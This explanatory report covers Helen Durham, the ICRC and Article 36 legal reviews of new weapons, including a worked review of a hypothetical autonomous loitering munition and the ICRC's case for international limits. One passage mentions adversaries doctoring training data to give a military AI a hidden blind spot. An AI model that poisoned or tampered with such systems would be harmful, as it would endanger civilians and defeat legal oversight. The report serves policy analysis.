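# Helen Durham and the ICRC on legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36

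## Who Helen Durham is and what she argued about new weapons

Helen Durham is an Australian lawyer who directed international law and policy at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva from 2014 to 2022. During that time, states began formal talks on weapons that choose their own targets, and the ICRC went from asking governments questions about such weapons to asking them for binding rules. Part of the legal argument depended on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a short 1977 provision that requires each state party to check whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. Durham's own writing deals less with Article 36 than with the underlying claim that the law of war already covers weapons nobody had thought of when states wrote it.

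International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how wars are fought and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 are its core. Additional Protocol I supplements them for wars between states and contains many of the basic rules on the conduct of hostilities. The vast majority of states are party to it, according to the ICRC's factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons*. The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organisation that aids victims of war and promotes IHL to governments and armed groups. It cannot make or enforce law, so it can only ask states to adopt new rules.

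The talks on autonomous weapons take place under a different treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which deals with weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. A Group of Governmental Experts, which works by consensus, has met under the CCW since 2017. According to the legal scholar Ulgen, its task is to discuss the legal and ethical issues and whether new rules, binding or otherwise, are necessary.

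The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person activates it. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* of June 2019 uses an earlier wording, which refers to autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The definition covers a gun turret that, once someone switches it on, fires at whatever its sensors match to a stored profile, but not a drone that flies itself and waits for an operator to pick the target and fire.

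### From the Pacific to Geneva

Durham joined the Australian Red Cross in 1996 as its national manager for the laws of war, a job that included exercises with the Australian Defence Force, as she told the Australian legal magazine LSJ. From 2002 to 2006 she was the ICRC's legal adviser for the Pacific, based in Fiji, where she helped governments in the region ratify treaties, write the legislation to implement them and train their armed forces. Article 36 is also implemented inside ministries, since each state carries out its own reviews. After two years at a centre for military law and a second spell with the Australian Red Cross, she moved to Geneva in 2014 as the first woman and the first non-Swiss to hold the director's post.

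Durham directed a department of about 150 lawyers and 100 former military officers, as well as diplomats and policy advisers, so a paper from the department was not necessarily her own.

### The dragons

Durham's fullest signed statement on new weapons is a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, *Black magic, zombies and dragons* (2019). It shares its title with a keynote she had given that June at the Geneva Academy, *Black Magic, Zombies and Dragons* (2019). Each part of the title stands for a challenge to IHL. Black magic refers to the role of belief. A health minister in Papua New Guinea, who was also a tribal chief, once told her that the Red Cross emblem protects people who believe in it and protect it. Durham thinks the same is true of IHL, and that the law loses some of its power if the public hears only about violations. The zombies are people whom governments label terrorists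 and then treat as undeserving of legal protection, and the dragons are new weapons.

The image comes from the last episodes of the television series *Game of Thrones*, in which dragons burn a crowded city. Durham says the attack breaks the rule of distinction, which allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and the ban on superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering, which protects fighters as well as civilians. Both rules apply even though they were not written for dragons, because they concern who gets hurt and how, regardless of the weapon.

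She adds that the scene made her think about "the degree of human control" over new weapons. The comparison is weaker here. In the series, the dragon obeys its rider, so the burning of the city is an atrocity that a person chose to commit. A person who activates an autonomous weapon system may not know exactly what it will strike, or when.

Durham claims that IHL is "a living body of law" and will continue to give guidance as warfare changes. She mostly asserts this, although the example of the dragons suggests how the argument would go. She then names three areas where the ICRC sees significant implications from artificial intelligence: autonomous weapons that use AI, cyber and information warfare, and systems that feed into military decisions. In all of them, she writes, AI should "augment – not replace – human judgment". Software that flags a vehicle for an officer to examine would pass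 that test, at least if the officer really does examine it, but software that flags the vehicle and destroys it would not.

The ICRC's June 2019 paper, which the post lists as further reading, gives a legal reason for the test. Combatants must make context-specific judgements when they carry out attacks, and a loss of human control puts those judgements in doubt. Durham reports that the ICRC is still asking states to agree on international limits that would keep weapons and decisions to use force under human control. She does not say in the post whether the limits should be set by treaty.

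### An argument in two steps

Durham writes in the post that, in the ICRC's view, IHL regulates cyber operations that form part of an armed conflict otherwise fought by physical means, and that cyber operations alone might also amount to an armed conflict to which IHL applies. Where IHL applies, it prohibits cyber attacks on civilian objects and networks. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks and disproportionate ones, meaning attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

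Durham argues that saying the law of war governs cyber warfare neither encourages states to militarise cyberspace nor makes cyber warfare legitimate, though it might seem to accept such warfare as normal for states. It means only that a party which resorts to cyber operations is bound by limits.

Military and civilian networks are interconnected, which makes it hard in practice and in law to protect civilians from an attack on one of them. As a second step, states must therefore work out how to interpret the existing rules for cyberspace and assess whether they need more specific ones "to supplement the general rules".

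The order of Durham's argument matters, because a lawyer who opens by demanding new rules invites the reply that anything goes until they exist. Durham preempts that reply by first denying, in effect, that there is a "legal vacuum", though she does not use that phrase in the post. But this settles little for the people who have to design or use a weapon. A commander can know that an attack must not be disproportionate and still not know how to apply that rule to malicious code that may spread from an army's server to a hospital's.

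A government can agree that IHL applies to a technology and still conclude that no further rules are necessary, as some governments did for autonomous weapons. Durham says states should assess whether cyber operations require new rules. She reports that the ICRC had already gone further on autonomous weapons, holding that limits were needed.

Durham does not mention Article 36 in the post, which is a little surprising because legal review is the procedure Additional Protocol I provides for testing a new weapon against existing rules. Under a disclaimer below the post, the blog's contents "may not be interpreted as positioning the ICRC in any way" unless specifically indicated. Yet Durham writes "we" and "in our view" throughout, and gives her job title elsewhere on the blog. The fairest reading is that the dragons and the framing are hers, that she is a well-placed witness to what the ICRC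 was calling for in 2019, and that the ICRC's formal position has to come from its own papers.

### From limits to a treaty

In May 2021 the ICRC publicly backed new legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. Its president at the time, Peter Maurer, hoped this would spur political action on rules to prohibit and regulate them, according to Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021). In a 2025 interview, Devpolicy Talks' *Solving wicked humanitarian problems*, Durham said she had worked with the president on a call to diplomats for a new treaty. She said the ICRC had asked states for ten years to identify where in the chain of decisions humans should be involved, and had not received an answer it was happy with. That period fits the ICRC's own account, which dates its first public expression of concern about autonomous weapon systems to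 2011.

Durham argues for a treaty even though IHL already applies to these weapons. Her reason is that, in the ICRC's judgement, states had a decade to say what the existing law requires of the people who use them and had not done so.

This is slightly at odds with what she told JusticeInfo in 2016, in *World Humanitarian Summit Must Act on Rules of War*. She said then that the rules were not in crisis and that the problem was whether states and armed groups had the political will to follow them. I think the two views are compatible only up to a point. She gave that interview amid outrage over attacks on hospitals, where someone breaks a clear rule, whereas states disagreed about what the rule required for autonomous weapons.

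A treaty also needs political will, though, and the states keenest on a weapon are the least likely to sign its prohibition. Durham answered that objection when discussing the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which she worked on at the ICRC and which the nuclear-armed states have not joined. "You don't get smokers to develop anti-smoking law," she said in the 2025 interview, but she argued that the treaty gives others a norm to work towards and a place to apply pressure. She made a similar point to LSJ about landmines, saying that law can stigmatise a weapon and that the stigma changes behaviour over time.

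It is less certain whether that would work for autonomous weapon systems. A landmine is easy to recognise, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like one that an operator controls and differ only in its software. Durham thought a treaty might take ten years. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC were still jointly urging countries to adopt bans and restrictions, as Keaten reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

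### What she said about legal reviews

Durham spoke about Article 36 by name in September 2016, at a conference on weapons in Sanremo, Italy, organised by the ICRC and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law. Two of the panels dealt with legal reviews. In her closing remarks, published in the Institute's proceedings, *Weapons and the International Rule of Law* (2017), she said that participants had stressed the importance of reviews and that national implementation needed more encouragement "in light of low level of compliance with Art. 36".

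She then listed the incentives speakers had identified for states without a review procedure. Commanders have an interest in knowing that the weapons they use are lawful, as does the public for weapons under development, and allies want to know that their partners have reviewed their weapons. Speakers also saw openness about reviews as a way to deal with differing interpretations of the law, build confidence and exchange information on how to review new technologies.

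In nearly all of these remarks, Durham was summing up what other people had said. She thought the compliance problem worth repeating to a room of officials and officers, but she did not develop a position of her own. She did have a view on a related weakness, the lack of a reporting mechanism in the Geneva Conventions and their additional protocols. She pointed this out in the 2025 interview, and she counted the failure to create a forum where states could discuss their compliance among the unfinished business of her time in Geneva. Without such a mechanism or forum, a state can skip its Article 36 reviews, or do them badly, and not have to account for it to the other parties.

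Durham raised reviews again in late 2021 in *Opening Speech*, addressed to the national committees that help governments carry out IHL at home. She told them that IHL applies to all weapons, old and new, and that new means and methods of warfare were developing rapidly and often without constraint. She asked the committees to press states for limits on arms, through measures that included "conducting reviews" of whether the weapons, and the ways they are used, comply with IHL. That sounds like Article 36, but she did not name it, and the sentence comes in a passage about the spread and transfer of weapons, so she may have meant a broader kind of check.

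The developed argument about Article 36 appears in texts that the ICRC issued as an institution, not under Durham's name. In a 2021 statement to the UN General Assembly, for example, the ICRC called it "vitally important" to assess the legality of new weapons because the technology was moving so fast. Other ICRC officials also spoke about reviews in their own names. Cordula Droege, its chief legal officer, discussed their importance on the podcast Law and the Future of War, in *The ICRC's perspective on new technology and international humanitarian law*. Durham led the department while the ICRC was making this case, and she helped present its call for a treaty to governments. But the argument is the ICRC's, including the claim that reviews by each state alone cannot settle the limits on autonomous weapons.

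## How a state reviews a new weapon under Article 36

The ICRC's argument about new weapons begins with the claim that the law applies to every weapon, however novel. At a seminar in Brisbane in November 2018, Netta Goussac, a legal adviser in the ICRC's Arms Unit, said that weapons were developing faster than the law, "but that does not mean that new weapons exist in a legal vacuum". The quotation comes from *Australia*, the ICRC's short report on the event.

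The general rules of IHL apply whatever the weapon, as Durham illustrated the following year with dragons. Where no specific rule applies, the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Article 36 requires states to apply the law to a weapon before anyone uses it.

In an advocacy paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) made the fairly modest claim that IHL already restricts these weapons "but it does not provide all the answers".

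### What the text requires

Article 36, a single sentence, applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. It requires a state party to determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds the state, would prohibit their use "in some or all circumstances". Sweden and the United States had already set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol was adopted, according to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006).

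"Study, development, acquisition or adoption" covers everything from early research to entry into service. The legal scholar Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, thinks a review at the study stage can be light, with closer scrutiny once development starts. The ICRC wants a state that makes weapons, even for export, to review the design, then the prototypes, and to finish before it signs a production contract. A state that buys weapons has to do its own review before it signs, and cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another government's. Starting early can also save money, because procurement takes years and the weapon may turn out to be unlawful.

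Under the phrase "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can find that a weapon is always unlawful, like poison, or that it is lawful but can be used unlawfully, like an accurate rifle that a soldier aims at a civilian. The reviewer looks at the weapon's normal or expected use and does not have to foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. This keeps the review manageable, but the result depends heavily on how the armed forces describe the expected use.

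"Determine" refers to a legal judgement. Buchan points out that Article 36 does not require a state to ask whether the weapon is ethical, efficient or worth the money. The article also does not specify who should decide. The ICRC holds that each party needs at least a standing formal procedure, and that reviewers should draw on military, medical, technical and environmental expertise as well as legal advice. Buchan reads the duty more loosely and thinks an ad hoc committee or a single official would be enough. A commander with a legal adviser might even be enough, though probably not for a complicated AI system.

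### A loitering munition under review

Suppose that a state party wants to buy a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. An operator marks out ten square kilometres and launches the munition, which searches for up to an hour with an infrared camera. Its software compares the camera's images with stored profiles of armoured vehicles, and if it finds a match, the munition attacks without further human approval. That makes it an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition. A foreign army has used the same model for years, but it still counts as new because this state has never had it.

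**Is it a weapon, means or method?** The Protocol does not define these terms. A weapon is roughly an instrument for carrying out attacks, so the munition clearly qualifies. The camera and software belong in the review too. Buchan reports that the Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a missile review must consider a targeting sensor that is a critical component of the missile.

Means of warfare is a wider category. Buchan adopts a definition from Justin McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces. It includes equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. If the army also bought a program that scanned satellite images and suggested where to launch the munition, Buchan would want that reviewed too. Buchan also thinks states should review tools like Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used in Gaza to identify people and buildings as possible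 targets, even though humans made the final decisions. Klonowska, writing on the ICRC's blog, also argues for reviewing such tools, because they shape commanders' decisions. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review the program.

A method is the general way forces use a weapon. Sending the munitions out in swarms would be a method, and the state would have to review that too.

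**Does a specific rule ban it?** The reviewer checks the treaties the state has joined and customary law, the unwritten rules that become binding because states follow them as a matter of legal obligation. These rules ban poison, chemical and biological weapons, lasers designed to blind, and weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions bind only the states that have joined those treaties. The example munition has an ordinary explosive charge in a metal casing, and no treaty bans a weapon merely because it picks its own target, so the munition passes this test.

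Britain and Norway also consider likely changes in the law when they review a weapon. This would matter for autonomous weapons, because states are discussing a treaty on them. Buchan regards considering future law as sensible policy, but not as something Article 36 requires.

**Do the general rules ban it?** The reviewer first considers whether the weapon would cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, weighing the expected wounds and deaths against its military purpose. The ICRC suggests asking about the size of wounds, the likely death rate and whether a reasonably equipped medical facility could treat the injured. The injuries caused by blast and metal fragments are already familiar, but a weapon that injured people in a new way would require much more medical evidence. One small warhead is also unlikely to cause severe, lasting and widespread damage to the environment.

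The ban on indiscriminate weapons is harder to apply. It covers weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The reviewer therefore needs figures on accuracy, failure rates and the danger from unexploded warheads. Suppose trials show that the munition reliably distinguishes a tank from a lorry in open desert, but sometimes attacks a bulldozer when used among buildings. It is not indiscriminate by nature, because its users can direct it properly in the desert, even though they cannot do so among buildings.

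Better recognition would not solve every problem. The law protects an armoured ambulance, even though it is an armoured vehicle, and a tank crew that is trying to surrender. Proportionality is also hard to judge, because a tank may be parked beside a block of flats and its infrared profile does not show how many people are in the building.

The ICRC accepts that commanders usually apply such rules in the field, case by case. The reviewer has the narrower task of finding out whether they could use the weapon lawfully in foreseeable conditions. (How well anyone can test or predict what an autonomous weapon will do is a further problem, and one that the ICRC stressed.)

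**Does any other law apply?** The ICRC lists human rights law and environmental law as possibilities. The munition films whatever it flies over. If the army planned to keep hours of footage of towns, the reviewer should, by Buchan's reasoning about AI surveillance, consider the residents' right to privacy and perhaps limit the filming. Jevglevskaja, however, argues in *International Law and Weapons Review* (2021) that adding human rights to a review is unlikely to improve on the protection the law of armed conflict already gives.

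In its 2006 guide, the ICRC tells reviewers to turn to the Martens Clause when no treaty or customary rule is relevant. A weapon that existing rules do not cover would be contrary to the clause if, in itself, it violated the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. The ICRC cites the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 called the clause "an effective means of addressing rapid evolution of military technology".

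Buchan prefers to see the clause as an aid to interpreting the rest of IHL. Two judges who dissented from the 1996 opinion treated it as a standard that weapons must meet independently of other rules, but Buchan finds too little support for that in state practice. The United States told a CCW meeting in 2015 that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon".

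The disagreement could decide whether the munition passes review. If the clause is an independent standard, a reviewer might reject the munition because a machine selects the vehicle and kills its crew, even if the munition only hits tanks. If the clause is an aid to interpretation, the reviewer can use it to read the proportionality rule strictly but cannot reject the munition on the basis of the clause alone. In the ICRC's order of steps, the clause comes in only when no other rule applies, but the general rules apply to every weapon, so it is hard to see when a reviewer would ever reach it.

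If the reviewer finds that the law prohibits a weapon, the state must stop the purchase. The ICRC finds it hard to justify treating this finding as mere advice, since it concerns whether the state would break its legal obligations. If only some uses are unlawful, the reviewer can ask for changes to the weapon or approve it with conditions, which are then included in the rules of engagement or operating procedures.

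The conditions might confine the munition to open country, cut its search from an hour to fifteen minutes and require someone to check the area for medical vehicles before launch. The reviewer might also insist on a radio link that lets the operator call off an attack. Buchan similarly suggests that the reviewer give commanders a checklist for an armed ground vehicle that recognises combatants well at low speed in good weather but badly otherwise. If such conditions are impossible to meet or would not be enough, the reviewer may have to conclude that the state cannot deploy the weapon.

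**When must the state review a weapon again?** If the manufacturer later sends an update that adds lorries to the target profiles, the munition needs a new review, because the update changes what it attacks and civilians drive lorries. In Buchan's view, only a material change requires a new review, so a lighter airframe that merely saves fuel would not, and states have no duty to keep a weapon under continuous review. Australia, however, has said that it will review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. The ICRC also calls for a new review when new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance, so reports that the munition had been diving into tractors should prompt one. A new treaty commitment can also prompt a review.

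### How many states do this

By 2006 the ICRC knew of nine states with a national mechanism: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six had given the ICRC the documents that set up their procedures. France and the United Kingdom said they conducted reviews but had not shared their instructions. For Germany, the ICRC cited a manual that the defence procurement agency had commissioned. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) also described the procedures of nine countries, but its list included New Zealand and Switzerland and left out Australia and France.

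The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) put the number of countries known to conduct reviews at fewer than 20. In 2021 Jevglevskaja counted at least twenty: nine identified by the ICRC, four more whose reviewing officials she had interviewed, and seven that had told other governments they conducted reviews or complied with Article 36. Her higher figure may not reflect an increase, because the count depends largely on whose claims one accepts. Hers appears to be the latest count, though Buchan was still using the 2019 figure in 2026.

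The Protocol had 174 parties when Jevglevskaja wrote. Two of the twenty states she counted as conducting reviews, Israel and the United States, were not parties, so about one party in ten was known to do what Article 36 requires. She attended the CCW talks in March 2019 and remarked that delegates invoked Article 36 so often that a lay listener might think most of their states conducted reviews.

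The true number could be higher, because states do not have to publish their findings. The parties can ask one another about procedures. But there is no international oversight of reviews and no agreed standard for them, as the campaign group Article 36 (2016) pointed out.

### Whether states outside the Protocol are bound

Twenty-two states had not joined the Protocol when Jevglevskaja counted. They included India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States, several of which build military drones. In 2006 the ICRC wrote that the duty to review "arguably" applied to these states too. It reasoned that a state may not use unlawful weapons and must therefore find out whether a weapon is unlawful. But this argument supports reviews as a prudent step more than as a legal requirement.

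Customary law could bind states that have not joined the treaty. Buchan explains that a customary rule is hard to prove when so many states have joined a treaty, because they may simply be doing what the treaty requires, and few outsiders remain whose conduct could reveal a separate custom. International courts have sometimes accepted very wide membership as evidence in itself, and the case for custom is also helped by the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states had already addressed the assessment of future weapons. But most parties do not seem to carry out reviews, and the practice of outsiders does not add much support. The United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls reviews the "best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them obligatory.

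Buchan finds the ICRC's second argument more convincing. Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, which a state can hardly do if it sends its forces weapons it hasn't checked. Buchan agrees that this requires a review, but a narrower one than Article 36 does. The review would test the weapon only against IHL, and it would have to take place before the weapon reached the battlefield rather than from the first study onwards.

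The difference matters even for the United States, which reviews its weapons anyway, because a government can drop a policy more easily than a legal obligation. The question of whether all states are legally obliged to review new weapons also came up in the drafting of a CCW text on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes reviews as a legal obligation "for many states", which leaves open whether the others are obliged to conduct them.

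### The ICRC's guide and its long-promised update

The ICRC wrote its 2006 guide because Article 36 does not specify how to conduct a review, and few states had published anything that others could copy. The guide followed a 2001 expert meeting and a 2003 international conference at which states called for "rigorous and multidisciplinary review" of all new weapons. Government experts from ten countries commented on drafts of the guide, which is not binding.

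As part of the same effort, the ICRC held a three-day seminar in Brisbane in 2018 with the University of Queensland and a research programme on military technology. Officials and academics from 13 countries discussed Article 36 and the difficulties of reviewing cyber, space and autonomous weapons. Australia and New Zealand were the only countries in the Asia-Pacific region known to conduct reviews. Six of the 13 countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Papua New Guinea, Sri Lanka and Thailand) were on Jevglevskaja's list of states outside the Protocol, so the ICRC was partly addressing governments that Article 36 did not bind.

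By then the ICRC was already revising the guide. Jevglevskaja attributes news of an update to remarks by an ICRC legal adviser in October 2016, and The Strategist described the update as on the way in July 2019. The ICRC's April 2021 factsheet still referred readers to the original. In August 2026 the web page for the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* still described the 2006 text and mentioned no new edition, so the update had apparently not appeared.

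Governments have begun to discuss with each other how to review autonomous weapons. Australia convened expert meetings on the subject in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. Government experts spent the first day of the Geneva meeting presenting their national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

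## Why the ICRC said national reviews were not enough for autonomous weapons

Governments were recommending legal reviews as an answer to autonomous weapons in 2015, and at least nine, including Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, brought up Article 36 reviews at a CCW meeting that November. The ICRC told the same meeting that autonomous weapons raised "fundamental questions" about the role of humans in the use of force, and that states could not leave these "solely" to national reviews. It wanted states to look for common ground on where to set limits. The campaign group Article 36 quoted the statement in its 2016 paper, and *Bombing, burning, and killer robots*, Reaching Critical Will's report on the meeting, records the ICRC making the same point.

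The word "solely" matters because the ICRC did not object to reviews themselves. It called them "essential" in its general statement to that meeting, *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). Seven months earlier, in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), the ICRC had asked states to share their reviews of weapons already in service that select and attack targets on their own, as some air defence systems do. It thought the lessons could guide an international discussion of limits, though it was not yet calling for a ban. But the states that favoured openness mostly meant openness about their procedures, according to the organisation Article 36, and a procedure shows little about what a state has allowed.

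In April 2016 the ICRC raised a more practical objection. *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a paper for a CCW meeting of experts, explained why a reviewer would struggle to foresee what an autonomous weapon would do. It set out three ways forward: strengthen national reviews, define the problematic weapons and limit them, or work out how much human control the law and ethics require. The ICRC favoured the third, alongside better reviews. That same month Kathleen Lawand, the head of its arms unit, called states' new attention to Article 36 a "very positive spin-off" of the debate, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems*.

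By March 2019 the ICRC was putting this more bluntly. It told the Group of Governmental Experts that robust reviews were essential but "not a substitute for States working towards internationally agreed limits" (ICRC, 2019). The section on reviews in its report from the same year, *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts*, is mostly about how to make reviews work. The argument for international limits appears a few pages earlier, under autonomous weapons, so someone who read only the section on reviews could think the ICRC was asking just for better reviews.

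### Predicting what the weapon will do

A reviewer who tests a rifle does not need to know whom soldiers will shoot with it, because a soldier will decide that later and will be bound by the law. An autonomous weapon system selects targets itself, so the ICRC concluded in 2016 that a reviewer would need "a very high level of confidence" that the weapon can do this in compliance with international humanitarian law.

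A reviewer assessing the loitering munition from the earlier example does not know which ten square kilometres it will search, in which war, or what will be parked there. According to the ICRC's 2016 paper, a weapon's predictability depends on such things as its task, its targets, its surroundings, how far it moves, how long it operates and whether someone can switch it off. A fixed gun that shoots down incoming rockets over an empty perimeter is predictable in nearly all these respects. Several of the same factors make the loitering munition hard to predict, and a version that adapted its own behaviour or flew in a swarm would be even harder to predict.

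In 2019 the ICRC went further, writing that the interaction of an autonomous weapon with a dynamic environment "cannot be simulated in advance of use". That seems too strong, since armed forces regularly simulate environments, though they cannot know whether a simulation includes the conditions that will make the weapon fail. The SIPRI researcher Boulanin (2015) described the problem more carefully in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, explaining that designers build the software on a model of the world and that the system may react unexpectedly to events the model leaves out.

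*Legal Reviews of Military AI*, a July 2026 article by Goussac and Liivoja on the law blog Opinio Juris, gives further reasons why tests can mislead. AI systems can be opaque, so that nobody can inspect their reasoning, and brittle, so that they perform worse when conditions differ from their training data. They are also open to tampering. An enemy who slipped doctored images into the munition's training data could leave it with a blind spot that ordinary trials would never expose. The company that built the system often holds the information a reviewer needs, and may treat it as a trade secret.

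Even honest, well-run tests prove less than one might expect. The following calculation is this report's illustration, not the ICRC's. Suppose the munition goes through 3,000 independent trials, each ending in a decision to attack or not, and never attacks the wrong thing. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. So the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the munition makes a wrong attack in no more than about one in a thousand cases.

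If an army's munition made 10,000 such decisions in a war, it might therefore attack about ten wrong targets, and this would still be consistent with the test results. Lowering the upper bound to one in ten thousand would require about 30,000 trials without a mistake. A single mistake in the original 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The bound also holds only for the conditions of the trials. If 2,900 trials were in open desert and 100 were among buildings, the clean record among buildings supports a bound of only about 3%. If nobody tested the munition in snow, the trials give no bound for snow. And 3,000 passes over the same six tanks don't count as 3,000 independent trials.

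An error rate of 0.1% is not necessarily too high. Soldiers also make mistakes, and a state might accept that rate for a weapon it used only in empty desert. Boulanin asked whether a system that recognises the correct target 80% of the time would be good enough, or whether it had to do so every time, and thought the answer would depend on the target, the weapon's effects and the surroundings. In its oral statement of April 2016, *Autonomous weapons* (2016), the ICRC also asked what level of predictability and reliability states considered necessary. Better testing can help a reviewer measure the munition's reliability, but the reviewer still needs a standard to judge it against, and existing law does not set a figure.

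### When the weapon changes after approval

A reviewer approves a particular version of a weapon, and the version in use two years later may behave differently. Goussac and Liivoja note that companies increasingly supply military AI as a service and keep updating or retraining it while armed forces use it. The state then has to decide when a change makes the system new enough to need another review.

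Buchan's answer is that only a material change requires a new review. This works well when the manufacturer adds lorries to the munition's target profiles, but less well for retraining. A retrained munition might attack the same classes of vehicle as before and score better overall, yet do worse at recognising ambulances in the rain. The 3,000 clean trials were run on the old version, so someone has to test the new one to find out whether the change is material, and that testing is already a large part of a review.

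The ICRC recommended in 2019 that states review autonomous weapons earlier, at shorter intervals and more than once during development. Goussac and Liivoja find a firmer legal basis for reviewing weapons already in service. It is Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, whose duty is not limited to new weapons or to the period before use.

Weapons that keep learning in the field are harder to review. In 2016 the ICRC wrote that such systems "would by their nature be unpredictable". For example, if a fleet of reusable armed drones adjusted their targeting after every mission, each drone could learn something different. By the time reviewers examined one, it might already have attacked in a way that nobody had approved. To prevent that, each review would have to cover everything the drone might learn before the next review, which in practice means restricting what it can learn. The Lieber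 Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* says that states must apply "higher diligence" to systems with learning capabilities, which is sensible but doesn't establish how much learning reviewers should allow.

A state can avoid the problem by switching off learning before it deploys the weapon, so this is one of the weaker grounds for saying that reviews can never be enough. However, switching off learning does not address software updates from the manufacturer.

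### Judgements that depend on the moment of attack

Distinction and proportionality can depend on facts that last only a few minutes, such as a tank crew climbing out to surrender or a bus breaking down beside the tank. In its 2019 report, the ICRC held that combatants must assess such facts reasonably close in time to the attack. Any planning assumptions they rely on must still be valid when the attack takes place. A reviewer works months or years earlier and cannot make these assessments for them.

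The ICRC therefore said reviewers must make sure that a commander who uses the weapon as intended can still make the judgements IHL demands. If they doubt this, they must reject the weapon or limit its use. Under this test, the reviewer of the munition has to assess both how accurately the camera recognises tanks and how much the commander can still decide.

Buchan is more optimistic about what a review can do, describing it as a two-sided or "dyadic process" that can help inform commanders how to use complex technologies such as AI lawfully. This meets part of the ICRC's concern. A commander who learns from the review that the munition sometimes mistakes bulldozers for tanks among buildings can keep it out of towns. But most of that advice is useful only until launch. Forty minutes later, the munition is still searching, and unless someone is watching and can call it off, the commander is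 relying on the area not having changed.

Some of the early scepticism depended on the technology of the time. In April 2015 the ICRC had "serious doubts" that autonomous weapon systems could comply with IHL in any but the simplest environments. Boulanin wrote the same year that no existing weapon could weigh military advantage against expected civilian harm. AI has improved greatly since then, and each advance weakens arguments based on what machines cannot do.

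In 2019, the ICRC argued that the law is addressed to people, who must comply with it and answer for violations whatever machine they use. If that is right, an officer would still have a duty to judge proportionality even if a munition could do so as well as an experienced officer. Opponents can dispute the premise, but better test results for the weapon would not refute it.

### Each state judges its own weapons

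Campaigners and scholars make the institutional case against relying on reviews more than the ICRC does. The ICRC mentioned in 2016 that few states carried out reviews, and in 2019 it urged them to share their methods and, where feasible, their results. It treated secrecy as something states could reduce, while the campaign group Article 36, which wanted a ban, considered it a reason not to rely on reviews at all.

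The group pointed out that only a state considering an autonomous weapon would review it. That state would not have to tell anyone that a review was under way, and other governments would have no formal way to object, even if they expected to face the weapon in a war. Reviewers may also be unable to bind their own governments. Boulanin wrote in 2015 that Germany's steering group made recommendations and that Sweden's delegation could not issue legally binding decisions.

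The advocacy group Article 36 also found a lack of evidence that reviews had ever stopped a state from adopting a problematic weapon. This is weak evidence against reviews, because the public will probably never hear about it if a ministry drops a project on legal advice. But the same secrecy means that others have to take a government's word that its reviews work.

Even if reviews were open, three conscientious states could examine the same loitering munition and reach three different conclusions. One might approve it for use anywhere, provided that someone first checks the area for medical vehicles. Another, which takes human rights law and likely future rules into account, might confine it to open desert. The third might reject it because its lawyers believe the Martens Clause forbids letting software select a crewed vehicle as a target. No outside body would decide which state was right,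 and no state's finding would bind the others. The most permissive state could field the munition first. Its approval might also make the next system easier to approve, a danger that the NGO Article 36 saw in reviewing weapons one by one.

Finding a weapon lawful also doesn't settle whether anyone should use it. In its oral statement of April 2016, the ICRC said that even if autonomous weapon systems were lawful, "humanity may very well insist" that people keep making the decisions to kill and destroy. In March 2019 the ICRC said its ethical concerns were the loss of human agency, moral responsibility becoming too diffuse, and damage to human dignity. It thought these concerns were most acute for weapons designed to target people directly.

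Reviewers could consider ethics under the Martens Clause, if they accept that it can make a weapon unlawful. But a handful of officials would be deciding what the public conscience dictates, probably in private and for one weapon at a time. People disagree about the ethics, and someone who expects autonomous weapons to hit fewer civilians may think banning them is worse than allowing them. A military lawyer has no special authority to settle that disagreement, especially for other countries.

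### If every state reviewed well

If every state had a competent review body, with engineers on staff, access to the manufacturer's code, a proper testing budget and a habit of publishing its findings, low compliance, secrecy and missed software updates would no longer be objections. Good reviewers would still be unable to predict everything an autonomous weapon might do, but under the ICRC's own 2019 test, they would respond by restricting the weapon or refusing it.

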